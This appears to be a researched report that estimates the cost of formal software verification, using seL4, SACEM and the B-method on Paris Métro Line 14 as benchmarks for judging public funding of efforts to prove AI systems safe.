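# Public funding for proving AI systems safe, compared with what seL4 and the B-method took

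## What is counted when a proof is priced?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. A test checks a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows. Engineers have used formal verification on train control, operating systems, compilers and cryptographic code, and governments now pay researchers to extend it to AI systems and the software around them. Whether that funding is enough depends on what a proof costs, and published costs are hard to compare because they include different things.

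Two finished projects give the best idea of what a proof costs. The first, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' use of the processor and memory. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* the first machine-checked proof that the C code of a complete general-purpose kernel follows its specification.

With the B-method, developers prove software as they write it, turning an abstract model into code in small steps. Its showpiece is the safety software of the driverless Paris Métro Line 14. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody had found a bug in that software since the team completed the proof.

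*Safeguarded AI*, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a budget of £59m and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It pays for tools that AI agents could use to produce models, specifications and proofs, and for trials of those tools, which ARIA now directs at cybersecurity.

### A proof in miniature

Take a car park with 100 spaces and a barrier at the entrance. The specification is that the number of cars inside never falls below 0 or rises above 100. The program keeps a counter `c`, sets it to 0 at the start, and runs these lines whenever a car arrives:

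```
if c < 100:
    raise_barrier()
    c = c + 1
```

A verification tool combines the specification and the code into proof obligations, small theorems that a person or a program must then prove. There are two here:

- At the start, 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100.
- For every whole number c, if 0 ≤ c ≤ 100 and c < 100, then 0 ≤ c + 1 ≤ 100.

Both obligations are true, the second because a whole number below 100 is at most 99. If the programmer had typed `c <= 100` in the first line, the second obligation would fail at c = 100, which would point directly to the bug. The tools for B work the same way. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes them as generating obligations to prove that the stated properties are consistent, that the starting values satisfy them, and that every operation preserves them. A property that every operation must preserve is called an invariant.

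So far the specification describes a counter, but the owner cares about cars. A more faithful model would contain the set S of cars inside, and an arrival would add a car x to S. The code has no such set, so somebody has to prove that the counter represents it correctly. This step from model to code is a refinement, and it rests on a linking statement, c = |S|, where |S| is the number of cars in the set. The new obligation is to prove that if c = |S| and x is not already in S, then c + 1 = |S ∪ {x}|. The condition on x fails if a car leaves past a broken exit sensor and comes back, because the model still has that car in S. The proof then no longer applies.

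A computer would prove all three obligations instantly. Real systems produce thousands, and the automatic prover can't prove some of them without a person guiding the argument, which is called interactive proof. In one train-control project that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the prover handled 83% of 23,000 obligations alone. The seL4 team relied on people throughout, working in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. Most of the cost of a proof is the time of the people who write or guide it.

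### What the proof leaves out

A barrier that never opens would satisfy the car-park specification. Klein and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their own kernel, writing that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it are easier to find, and that whole classes of bugs disappear. The record supports them. The seL4 project knows of no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but it still tests that code to confirm that the specification describes what the developers intended.

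The assumptions are everything a proof takes for granted. In the car park example, they include working sensors and a counter that behaves like a whole number. An 8-bit counter only goes up to 255, so in a car park with 300 spaces it would return to 0 while cars were still arriving, and a proof about ideal whole numbers would miss this. The 2009 seL4 proof took for granted the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware. In railways, Lecomte and colleagues point out that no software reaches the highest safety level by itself, even with a B proof, because the safety case must also deal with the ways hardware can fail.

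Removing an assumption from a proof takes work. The seL4 team later checked the compiled program against the C code so that nobody had to trust the compiler, and Klein (2014) puts the effort at about two person-years (a person-year is one person's full-time work for a year). A proof that took less effort may therefore simply rest on more assumptions. This matters more as AI takes over the search for proofs. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit.

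### Four costs behind one figure

Published totals tend to mix four kinds of work.

Somebody has to write the specification and the model. The abstract specification for seL4 took only four person-months, but the team then made some 300 changes to it while proving the first refinement, about half of them because of bugs. Part of the work of getting the specification right is therefore counted as proof effort. A kernel's environment is also fairly easy to model, because it is a processor with a manual. An AI system that balances a power grid needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which it acts, and there is little reason to expect four person-months to be enough to write one.

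Most people think of a proof's cost as the cost of proving one particular system. That cost covers the theorems about the system's code and specification, and it recurs with every new system.

About 9 of the roughly 20 person-years that Klein assigns to the original seL4 proof went into tools and research that later projects can reuse. He expected a similar proof for a new kernel to need only 6 person-years in all. That saving depends on the new system being similar to seL4.

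A total that stops when the proof is finished leaves out the work of repairing it when the code later changes. Small local optimisations to seL4 took little effort to re-verify, but one new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year because it broke properties that much of the existing proof relied on.

Honest totals for the same project can differ widely. Suppose a team builds and verifies the controller of a flood barrier, and two people then maintain the proof for five years.

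| Work | Person-years | Counted in "5" | Counted in "12" | Counted in "25" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and model | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Proof of this controller | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tools and research | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Ordinary design and programming | 3 | no | no | yes |
| Maintenance of the proof | 10 | no | no | yes |

The proof engineers could truthfully report 5 person-years, the research funder 12, and the owner of the flood barrier 25. A second team with a similar controller and the same tools might also truthfully report 7 person-years for its specification and proof.

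The published effort for seL4's proof also depends on what is counted: 11 person-years for the kernel-specific part, or about 20 with tools and research. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 for the whole project, which includes designing and programming the kernel but not later maintenance. The totals that include tools and research are the fairer comparison for a programme that must invent its methods. The lower figures suit a buyer who wants a second copy of something that already exists.

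### From pounds to people

Research budgets are given in pounds and the effort of a proof in person-years, so comparing them requires a conversion. This report counts people wherever a source gives figures for them, and otherwise converts money to person-years at £100,000 to £250,000 each. At those rates, £10m pays for between 40 and 100 person-years. The range of rates is an assumption, and it has to cover salaries, pensions, offices, equipment and administration.

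*Exploration of the Costs of Research Methodology* puts the full economic cost of British university research at about £214,000 per full-time researcher in 2020/21, which falls within that range. (The document appears to be an annex to a study of research costs that UKRI (2022), the UK's main public research funder, put out to tender.) The calculation counts academics only for the share of their time spent on research, but counts research assistants and fellows in full.

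The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) puts the cost of university research across the UK at £19.1bn, up from £15.1bn in 2020/21. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, the average cost per researcher would now be about £270,000, above the top of the range. The number has probably risen, which would lower the average, but there is no matching headcount to confirm this.

On the other hand, the average includes hospital and chemistry laboratories, while proof work needs little more than desks and computers. J M Consulting's *Review of research cost relativities based on the Transparent Approach to Costing* (2011) found that research cost 2.9 times as much per academic in laboratory sciences as in the humanities and social sciences, and 3.7 times as much in medicine and dentistry. Those ratios are old, and they exaggerate the gaps because they leave research assistants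 out of the headcount, but laboratory and medical research almost certainly does cost more per person.

The seL4 project provides a rough check from outside Britain. Klein puts the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code, for 22.7 person-years of work. Over 8,700 lines, that is about $140,000 per person-year in the prices of the time. This is consistent with the assumed range, although the lower end looks cheap for a British university today.

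Two features of research funding can distort the conversion from money to person-years. According to *Costs you can apply for*, EPSRC, one of UKRI's research councils, pays 80% of a project's full economic cost and the university pays the rest. An £800,000 grant therefore represents £1m of work, or five person-years at £200,000 each instead of four. Large computing bills have the opposite effect, because they leave less money for staff. Where a programme publishes its terms or staff numbers, those should replace the general rate.

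### Why not price by the line?

A price per line of code is unreliable, although lines are easy to count. In 2009 Klein and colleagues quoted an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a demanding conventional security certification, which would have made seL4 an $87m job. Five years later Klein called the figure an embarrassing typo for $1,000. Anyone who had used the original figure to argue that proof was cheap had overstated the cost of conventional certification tenfold.

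Even correct counts measure different things in different projects. Line 14 had over 110,000 lines of B models for 86,000 lines of Ada code, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. seL4 had 200,000 lines of Isabelle script for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 to 1. The eighteenfold difference between these ratios does not measure relative difficulty per line of code. The B lines are models, and the prover supplies many of the proofs automatically, while the Isabelle lines contain the proofs themselves. It is also unclear which code to count, since the seL4 proof covered only about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines.

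Proof effort grows faster than system size. A proof must show that every operation preserves every invariant, so a system with 4 invariants and 3 operations has 12 such obligations, and one with 8 invariants and 6 operations has 48. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues examined real proofs and found that effort rose in proportion to a proof's length. The length, however, rose roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of distinct definitions it used.

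The quadratic pattern held within each of the study's six projects, though the multipliers varied widely. In a broader survey of about 200 Isabelle proof collections, which the study cites, it held for only about 50, mostly in software verification. The study does not claim to predict costs, and it notes that Fermat's Last Theorem is short to state but took centuries to prove. Within seL4, however, specification size also rose in proportion to code size. If both relations carried over to a similar system ten times as large, its proof would cost about a hundred times as much, or ten times as much per line of code.

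## What did the seL4 proof cost?

Published totals for seL4 range from 11 to 30 person-years, mostly because they cover different parts of the project. The best-documented figure is 22.7 person-years, which covers both the kernel and its proof.

### What the team proved

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof leaves out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel up. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle script, which Trustworthy Systems compares to a stack of A4 paper half a metre high.

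Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does, the executable specification defines how, and the C code is the program itself. For example, the scheduler decides which thread (roughly, which running program) gets the processor next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run. In the executable specification, it searches queues ordered by priority, and the C code implements that search with pointers and arrays.

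The team then proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the lower level never does anything the higher level forbids. To do this they defined a relation R between the states of the two levels and proved, for every kind of step the kernel can take:

- If R(s, σ) holds and the lower level can move from s to s′, then the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

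For the scheduler, this means proving that the thread the queues produce is always ready, which requires also proving that the queues stay consistent with the threads' recorded states. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

The executable specification began as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle, and programmers rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast. Nobody has to trust either translation, because the proof connects the C code directly to the specifications.

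The proof relied on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and it applied only to single-processor machines using one ARM processor design.

The team also designed the kernel to be easy to verify. They disabled interrupts during most kernel operations and avoided some features of C, including `goto` statements and pointers to local variables. Klein and colleagues considered their freedom to change the code essential to finishing on time. Verifying software that the team can't change would probably cost more.

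### What the proof found

Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Klein explains in *Correct OS kernel?* that most were typos, misreadings of the specification or changes that a programmer had made in one place but forgotten in another. But almost all were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero.

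Klein counts roughly 460 problems across the code, design and specification. The first refinement exposed the flaws in the algorithms. The later refinement, from the executable specification to C, took about three person-years and found roughly one bug per person-week.

### Where the person-years went

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the fullest breakdown.

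| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement (abstract to executable specification) | 8 |
| Second refinement (executable specification to C) | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The team describes all of these entries as rough, conservative estimates, so they are less precise than their decimals suggest. The team counted each contributor's effort week by week only for some later proofs, and some of those counts were lower than its earlier estimates.

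Work on invariants took about 6.4 person-years, which was 80% of the effort on the first refinement and more than half of the effort on the kernel-specific proof. One invariant is that each entry in the scheduler's queues always links back correctly to the entry before it. Few functions manage the queues, but the team had to show that no other pointer operation in the kernel could damage them. The team proved about 80 such invariants for the executable specification.

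Klein reports that most of the seL4 verification engineers had no PhD and many had never worked on theorem proving before. They learned on the job, though he recommends having at least one experienced person on such a team.

### Which total to use

The proof and its tools took 20 person-years, and designing and programming the kernel brought the total to 22.7.

The figure of 25 person-years is older. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where the team worked, list 12 person-years for verifying the kernel, 10 for frameworks and a little over 2 for design, programming and testing. Those entries add up to about 24, so the total of 25 looks rounded. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, explains that the total also includes exploratory work and models that the team later left out of the proof. The 25 already includes the 2.2 person-years spent building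 the kernel, so adding them again to get about 27 would count them twice. Klein's figure of 30 was a deliberate overestimate, which he used to show that even at $200,000 per person-year the project would have cost only $6m.

One article wrongly concluded from the team's numbers that verified software costs 25 times as much as software with no verification or testing. In a reply on the seL4 mailing list, Toby (2015), a member of the team, thought the mistake might have come from comparing the raw total of 25 person-years with the one person-year a simple kernel might take to write. He recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source.

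At £100,000 to £250,000 per person-year, 22.7 person-years would cost £2.3m to £5.7m today, tools included.

### Cost per line

The table below applies the 2014 figures to all 8,700 lines of C. The middle column leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools, and the last column uses the team's estimate for a similar new kernel.

| Measure | Whole project | Without tools | Estimated repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
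| Person-years | 22.7 | 13.7 | 8 |
| Person-years per 1,000 lines | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Cost per line | $362 | about $218 | $127 |

The ratio of 23 lines of proof to each line of C also depends on which lines are counted. Gernot Heiser, a senior member of the team, points out in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on his blog microkerneldude, that people wrote only 165,000 of the proof's 200,000 lines by hand. Counting only those lines lowers the ratio to 19. Dividing all 200,000 lines by the 7,500 lines of verified code raises it to 27.

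Estimates of the cost per line have varied even more. Klein earlier put it at about $700, almost twice the $362 in the 2014 paper, although his total of 25 person-years was only a tenth higher. Most of the difference comes from the price of labour, which works out at about $240,000 per person-year in his estimate and about $140,000 in the 2014 paper. Heiser gave a cost of under $400 per line in *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), another post on the same blog, but he excluded one-off spending on tools, which the 2014 figure includes.

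The team usually compares its costs with those of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products at seven levels. By the corrected rule of thumb for level 6, $1,000 per line, a program the size of seL4 would cost $8.7m. The kernel and its proof cost about $3.1m at the 2014 rate and about $6.1m at Klein's higher one. Level 6 also requires less than the seL4 proof does. According to *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), it requires only a semi-formal model of the design and an informal argument linking that model to the code.

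Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair. Certification mainly concerns security properties, whereas the seL4 proof covers functional correctness, and verification is only one part of a certification project. A rule of thumb is also weak evidence of actual costs. The proof was probably cheaper than the conventional route to high assurance, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

SLOCCount, a tool that estimates programming effort from program size, gives four person-years for a kernel like seL4 without any special assurance, so the verified kernel took between five and six times as much work. It took nearly four times as much work as Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel of the same family, which took about six person-years.

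Repeating the work would take an estimated 8 person-years, 2 for the kernel and 6 for its proof. Trustworthy Systems gives a looser figure of under 10. Klein says his estimate of 8 to 10 assumes the same team, so it does not include training new people. The price is less certain than the effort. The 2014 paper estimates $127 per line, Potts and colleagues about $200, and Klein about $230.

### Who paid, and for how long

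The Australian government funded NICTA through its communications department and the Australian Research Council. In its papers, the team acknowledges this general funding for NICTA but no grant for seL4, so the estimates of effort are the best guide to what the public paid for the proof.

After a pilot project, the main work ran from April 2005 to July 2009. Over those 51 months, 22.7 person-years is equivalent to a little over five people working full time. The proof of the kernel could not start at full speed while the kernel designers were building a first prototype with limited features, so the verification engineers mostly worked on their framework and general proof libraries. They then proved the first refinement for that limited kernel, extended it to the full one, and moved on to the C code.

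Over the next few years the team spent about 8.5 person-years on new proofs, not counting upkeep. The security proofs took 4.1 of these, the check of the compiled program took 2, and a formal description of how access rights are distributed in a system, with its own refinement proof, took another 2. The team spent the rest verifying a faster route for messages between programs.

The finished correctness proof greatly reduced the work needed to prove security properties. Proving integrity, the property that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. The team could prove it for the short abstract specification, and the refinement proofs then extended the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly for the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

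Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. Confidentiality means that one program's secrets cannot leak to another, and refinement does not automatically preserve it. If the specification allows the scheduler to pick any ready thread, an implementation could make the choice depend on a secret, which could then leak to another program that observes which thread ran. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs. This took 18.5 person-months, not counting the confidentiality proofs themselves.

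The proofs had grown to about 500,000 lines by 2015. Klein and colleagues later reported over 600,000 lines, almost half the size of the main public archive of Isabelle proofs.

### HACMS

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid to put seL4 into vehicles through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which had three 18-month phases. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for UAV cyber security programme* describes a four-and-a-half-year contract for a team that included Boeing and NICTA.

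HACMS began by giving a red team of professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles and all their source code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the red team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language designed to prevent memory errors. After 16 months the red team tried again for six weeks and could not break into the new version, which ran on an operating system other than seL4.

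In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer to separate the security-critical software from a copy of Linux running an unverified camera application. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots, in a similar way. This time the red team started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights, but in six weeks they could not get out or disrupt either vehicle's operation. They also attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying, which destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight controls.

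Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a page on the team's part in the programme, lists a successful helicopter flight with seL4 in July 2015. The helicopter's flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

Six weeks without a break-in is weaker evidence than a proof, and the tests excluded physical access to the vehicles. But the tests could check whether the proof's assumptions held well enough in a real vehicle, which the proof itself could not. Fisher and colleagues write that two existing verified systems, seL4 and the CompCert compiler, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. The program's four and a half years therefore came on top of the time that others had already spent on those proofs.

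### Is seL4 typical?

CompCert translates C programs into machine-level code. Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, wrote it and used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the translated program behaves like the original. Fisher and colleagues give the combined size of the code and proof as 42,000 lines and the effort as three person-years, compared with 13 person-years for seL4, excluding work on its tools.

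Fisher and colleagues list seL4's 13 person-years next to 480,000 lines of proof, but that count includes proofs the seL4 team wrote after 2009. The table below uses the 165,000 handwritten lines of the original proof instead. The figures for the other systems come from Fisher and colleagues.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, without tools | 174,000 | 13 | about 13,000 |
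| CompCert compiler | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 | under 5 | over 4,800 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 20,500 | 1 | 20,500 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 10,100 | under 2 | over 5,000 |
| Nucleus memory manager | 6,000 | 0.75 | 8,000 |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 | 0.5 | 11,000 |

The seL4 team wrote proof at almost the same rate as Leroy. Across the seven systems, lines of proof per person-year differ by a factor of about four, while total effort differs by a factor of 26. These rates are rough because lines in different proof languages are not equivalent, but they fit the seL4 team's finding that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. By this measure, seL4 took so much effort because it needed a very long proof, and anyone budgeting for a new proof has to predict its length.

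Code size is a poor predictor of proof length, as Heiser shows with a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification required only that the output be in ascending order and have the right length, a function that ignored the input numbers and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input rules this out but makes the proof longer, while the code stays the same. A low ratio of proof to code may therefore mean only that the specification is weak.

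The size of the specification should predict better, because the team's studies found that proof length grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved. Heiser's figures allow a rough check. The specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines and that of SeKVM, a verified hypervisor, has 1,700, so the seL4 proof should be about 8 times as long as SeKVM's. It is about 7 times as long. But a later, larger version of CertiKOS has 95,000 lines of proof for a specification of 1,400 lines, about 7 times as many as the rule would predict from seL4. With errors that large, the rule is too unreliable to base a budget on alone.

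The effort a proof takes also depends on the system's structure. Suppose that proving a system with a specification of size S takes S² units of effort, and that engineers can split it into k independent modules of equal size. Each module then takes (S/k)², and all of them together take k × (S/k)² = S²/k, so ten modules would need a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this argument vastly oversimplified, since the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original and engineers would also have to prove that the modules work together.

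CompCert comes fairly close to this favourable case. It translates a program in more than ten passes, so Leroy could divide the proof by pass, and a compiler's correctness can be stated briefly. In seL4, almost every part depends on the others, which is why much of the proof work went into invariants that cover the whole kernel. Software that can be divided like a compiler should therefore need much less proof than a kernel of the same size.

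All of these systems succeeded, but several similar projects fell short. Klein and colleagues describe a 1970s attempt at UCLA that took five person-years to finish 90% of a kernel's specification but only 20% of the proofs about its code. Two later projects, VFiasco and Robin, produced a precise model of much of C++ but did not verify a substantial part of a kernel. Verisoft XT set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor but ended up demonstrating its techniques on a small, idealised one. A funder also has to pay for the failures. If one attempt in three succeeded and each took as much work as seL4, the funder would pay for about 68 person-years of work per finished kernel and proof.

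## What did the B-method cost before and during Line 14?

French engineers tried proof on a train-control system several years before they had usable tools for it, and the work was far more expensive than the B projects that followed. The system, SACEM, calculated a safe speed for each train on line A of the RER, the Paris region's express railway, and applied the emergency brake if the train exceeded that speed. Trains could then run every 2 minutes instead of every 2 minutes 30 seconds, which raised the line's capacity by 25% and saved Paris from building another line.

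### Proof by hand on SACEM

Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, interviewed the lead developer, GEC Alsthom (now Alstom), and RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro. The prototype had taken 170,000 hours of work and the commercial system another 145,000, a total of 185 person-years at about 1,700 hours each. Craigen and colleagues put the formal methods work at 120,000 hours, or about 70 person-years, for 9,000 lines of verified code, which is 13 hours per line.

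Accounts of SACEM often say that validating the software, through both testing and proof, took about 100 person-years. The survey's numbers roughly support this. GEC Alsthom reported that verification and validation cost 1.5 times as much as design. If these and design account for all the hours, validation took three-fifths of them, or about 110 person-years. Formal proof accounted for 32% of the validation effort, rewriting the specification for 22%, and testing for the rest. At £100,000 to £250,000 per person-year, 100 person-years would cost £10m to £25m today.

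The engineers began with Hoare logic. For every procedure in the code, they wrote what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards, and proved that the code leads from the first statement to the second. For a procedure that calculates braking distance, the first statement might be that the speed is within the train's limits, and the second that the calculated distance is at least what the train needs to stop. They found bugs this way, some of them dangerous, but considered the method very cumbersome. After a while they had three sets of proven software and did not know whether they were consistent with one another.

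RATP wanted a check on the validation. A team of ten rewrote the specification from the top down, using an early form of B, while others worked upwards from the proved procedures until the two met. The comparison revealed 15 to 20 differences. Writing from the customer's side, Bonvoisin (2016) reports in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* that track trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the test-based validation had finished, and that proof then exposed safety bugs the tests had missed. Bonvoisin's 2017 slides of the same title report about 20 unsafe scenarios, all corrected before the system entered service in 1989. RATP had seen no unsafe behaviour from SACEM in the 26 years since.

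The proof did not reduce testing, and GEC Alsthom concluded that using refinement during development would have been more efficient. The effort per line is less certain than the total hours, because sources give different sizes for the program. Craigen and colleagues count 15,000 lines, of which 9,000 were safety-critical and verified, whereas Bonvoisin's slides give more than 60,000.

### Who paid for the tools?

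GEC Alsthom next tried B on two smaller systems, using prototype tools it was developing with BP's research laboratory. On KVS, a speed-control system for the French national railways, the company gave up part of the proof to meet its deadlines. That project took about 30,000 hours, not counting hardware. On a system for the Calcutta metro, the developers specified, refined and proved all the software.

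In 1993 RATP began funding the conversion of Alsthom's prototype into an industrial product, Atelier B. It also required its supplier, Matra Transport (later part of Siemens), to use B for the safety software of Line 14. CLEARSY, the company that now develops Atelier B, dates the first distributed version to 1994 (*Historical Background*) and writes that the tool would not exist without RATP (*Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*).

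Lecomte's *The Big Picture*, a set of slides from CLEARSY, puts the cost at €3m over five years and lists RATP, the national railways and INRETS, a public transport research institute, as the participants. Assuming a person-year cost €75,000 to €150,000, that paid for 20 to 40 person-years. Lecomte mentions another reason for RATP's interest besides SACEM. Lyon had automated its metro Line D, and the automatic pilot had run into budget and schedule problems.

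The €3m does not include what Alsthom and BP had already spent on the prototype, or the work of Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method. It also excludes later development. In *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022), CLEARSY estimates that Atelier B had taken more than 100 person-years by then, with support from 24 collaborative research projects. Much of that work must have come after Line 14 opened in 1998, so it should not all be counted as part of that line's cost. But a buyer who wanted a tool as good as today's would have to count it.

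### From model to Ada

A B project starts with an abstract model, which describes the system's data as sets and functions and lists its invariants. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, a set of Atelier B slides about the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, gives an example. Engineers divide the track into blocks, and the abstract model includes a set O of occupied blocks. One safety property is, roughly, that O must contain every block in which a detector senses a train. If an operation could remove a block from O without checking its detector, a proof obligation would fail.

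The program also needs a practical way to store O. In the concrete model, an array a holds one true-or-false entry for each block, and the linking statement is O = {x : a(x) = true}. Suppose a train enters block b. The abstract operation replaces O with O ∪ {b}, and the concrete operation sets a(b) to true. If a′ is the array after that change, the obligation is:

- If O = {x : a(x) = true}, then O ∪ {b} = {x : a′(x) = true}.

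Developers keep refining the model until it contains only simple, deterministic instructions. A translator then turns these into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. Because the program is generated from the proved model, B developers can shape each step to make the next proof easy. On seL4, programmers wrote the C code by hand, and it had to be proved afterwards.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the translator correctly converts the model into Ada. At Roissy, Siemens reduced its dependence on this assumption by translating the model twice and running the result on a system designed to detect processing errors.

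B also suits some programs much better than others. GEC Alsthom told Craigen and colleagues that B could not express real-time constraints or processes running at the same time. Line 14's safety software avoided much of this difficulty because, according to Abrial in *Formal Methods*, each part runs in sequence as a single task that cannot be interrupted, and repeats every 350 milliseconds. Software of this kind also uses simple data types, which Lecomte and colleagues list as integers, true-or-false values and tables of integers. A B model of a train controller therefore raises few of the pointer problems that took the seL4 team so much work.

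### The proof of Line 14

The safety-critical part of Line 14's software, about a third of the whole, controls the running and stopping of trains and the opening of train and platform doors. The B model had 115,000 lines and produced 86,000 lines of Ada. (Some sources give 150,000 lines of Ada, which includes data about the track and trains.) Atelier B generated 27,800 proof obligations, and people had to guide the proofs of 2,254 of them, according to *Météor*, the 1999 paper on the project by Behm, Benoit and colleagues.

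The usual figure for this interactive work, 7.1 person-months, is an estimate by Abrial, not a total from timesheets. It assumes that one person completes 15 interactive proofs a day and works 21 days a month, which gives 315 proofs a month. The table compares Line 14 with two later Siemens projects, the Roissy shuttle and the Canarsie Line of the New York subway. The Roissy figures come from Abrial. The Canarsie figures come from Dollé (2007), *B in Large-Scale Projects*, and Mentré (2014), *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a mailing-list post that draws on a Siemens paper.

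| | Line 14 (1998) | Canarsie (2006) | Roissy (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | about 273,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | over 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | about 82,500 | 43,610 |
| Share proved interactively | 8.1% | – | 3.3% |
| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 9 | 4.6 |

The Canarsie figure seems to be a record of staff time, and it fits Abrial's rate. At 315 proofs a month, nine person-months would cover about 2,800 obligations, or 3.4% of the total, almost the same share as at Roissy.

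Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody found a bug after the proof, either in later testing or in operation. Bonvoisin agrees that the software has needed no modification since it entered service, and Lecomte notes that it was still at version 1.0 in 2010. That record is impressive, but RATP had also paid for a second safeguard.

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how RATP validated the software independently, using different methods from Matra's. RATP's engineers built 23 models of their own and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulated line. They raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. The developers corrected every safety-critical anomaly before the final release.

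The anomalies could still be consistent with the claim about bugs. They turned up during development, so some may have been in versions that Matra had not finished proving, and others may have been mistakes in the specification that the code implemented correctly. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many were of each kind. But RATP clearly did not treat the proof as sufficient, and the price of RATP's validation does not appear in any published cost of Line 14.

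Matra proved a generic program and kept the data on track layout and train characteristics separate, so the data also had to be checked. RATP did this by running the data-generation process in reverse and comparing the result with the original data. This check alone exposed a great many errors.

### What did the tool money buy?

Atelier B proved about 92% of Line 14's 27,800 proof obligations automatically. At Abrial's rate of 15 proofs a day, it would have taken people roughly 88 person-months to guide all the proofs, instead of 7.1.

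High rates like this depend partly on the engineers, who write proof rules and reusable proof scripts for their own projects. At Roissy, the prover proved 89% of the obligations at its lowest setting and another 3% at the next. Then 61 generic scripts proved 5%, and people proved the remaining 3%. They often used one proof for several obligations, so they needed only 745 different proofs.

A false added rule could let the prover accept a false theorem, so the Roissy team had to validate its 290 rules. The prover confirmed 243, and people either helped validate the other 47 or did it themselves.

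By this estimate, automatic proof saved about 81 person-months on Line 14, or a little under seven person-years. That probably overstates the tool programme's contribution, because Alsthom's prototype already included a prover and a person could do more than 15 of the easy proofs in a day. But the calculation also leaves out repeated proofs, since it counts each obligation once and teams prove many of them again whenever a model changes. Even so, the saving in interactive proof on Line 14 was probably much smaller than the 20 to 40 person-years that the tool programme may have paid for. The investment made sense mainly because other lines could use the same tools, and because Matra could hardly have attempted a proof on this scale without them.

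Siemens later automated much of the refinement too. Line 14's engineers had written their concrete models by hand, but for Roissy a tool with a library of rewriting rules produced 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. The generated code ran about 10% less efficiently, which Siemens accepted in return for a large cut in development costs.

### Where the rest of the effort went

Seven person-months is a small part of what it took to produce proved software for Line 14. No breakdown of the total seems to exist, but there are breakdowns for both later projects. Atelier B gives this one for Roissy:

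| Work | Share of effort | Proof as a share of that work |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model | 55% | 29% |
| Concrete model | 24% | 46% |
| Project management | 8% | – |
| Finalisation | 8% | – |
| Warm-up | 5% | – |

Proof therefore took about 27% of the effort (0.55 × 0.29 + 0.24 × 0.46). In the abstract model phase, reading the requirements and asking questions about them took more time than proof did, a third of the phase's total.

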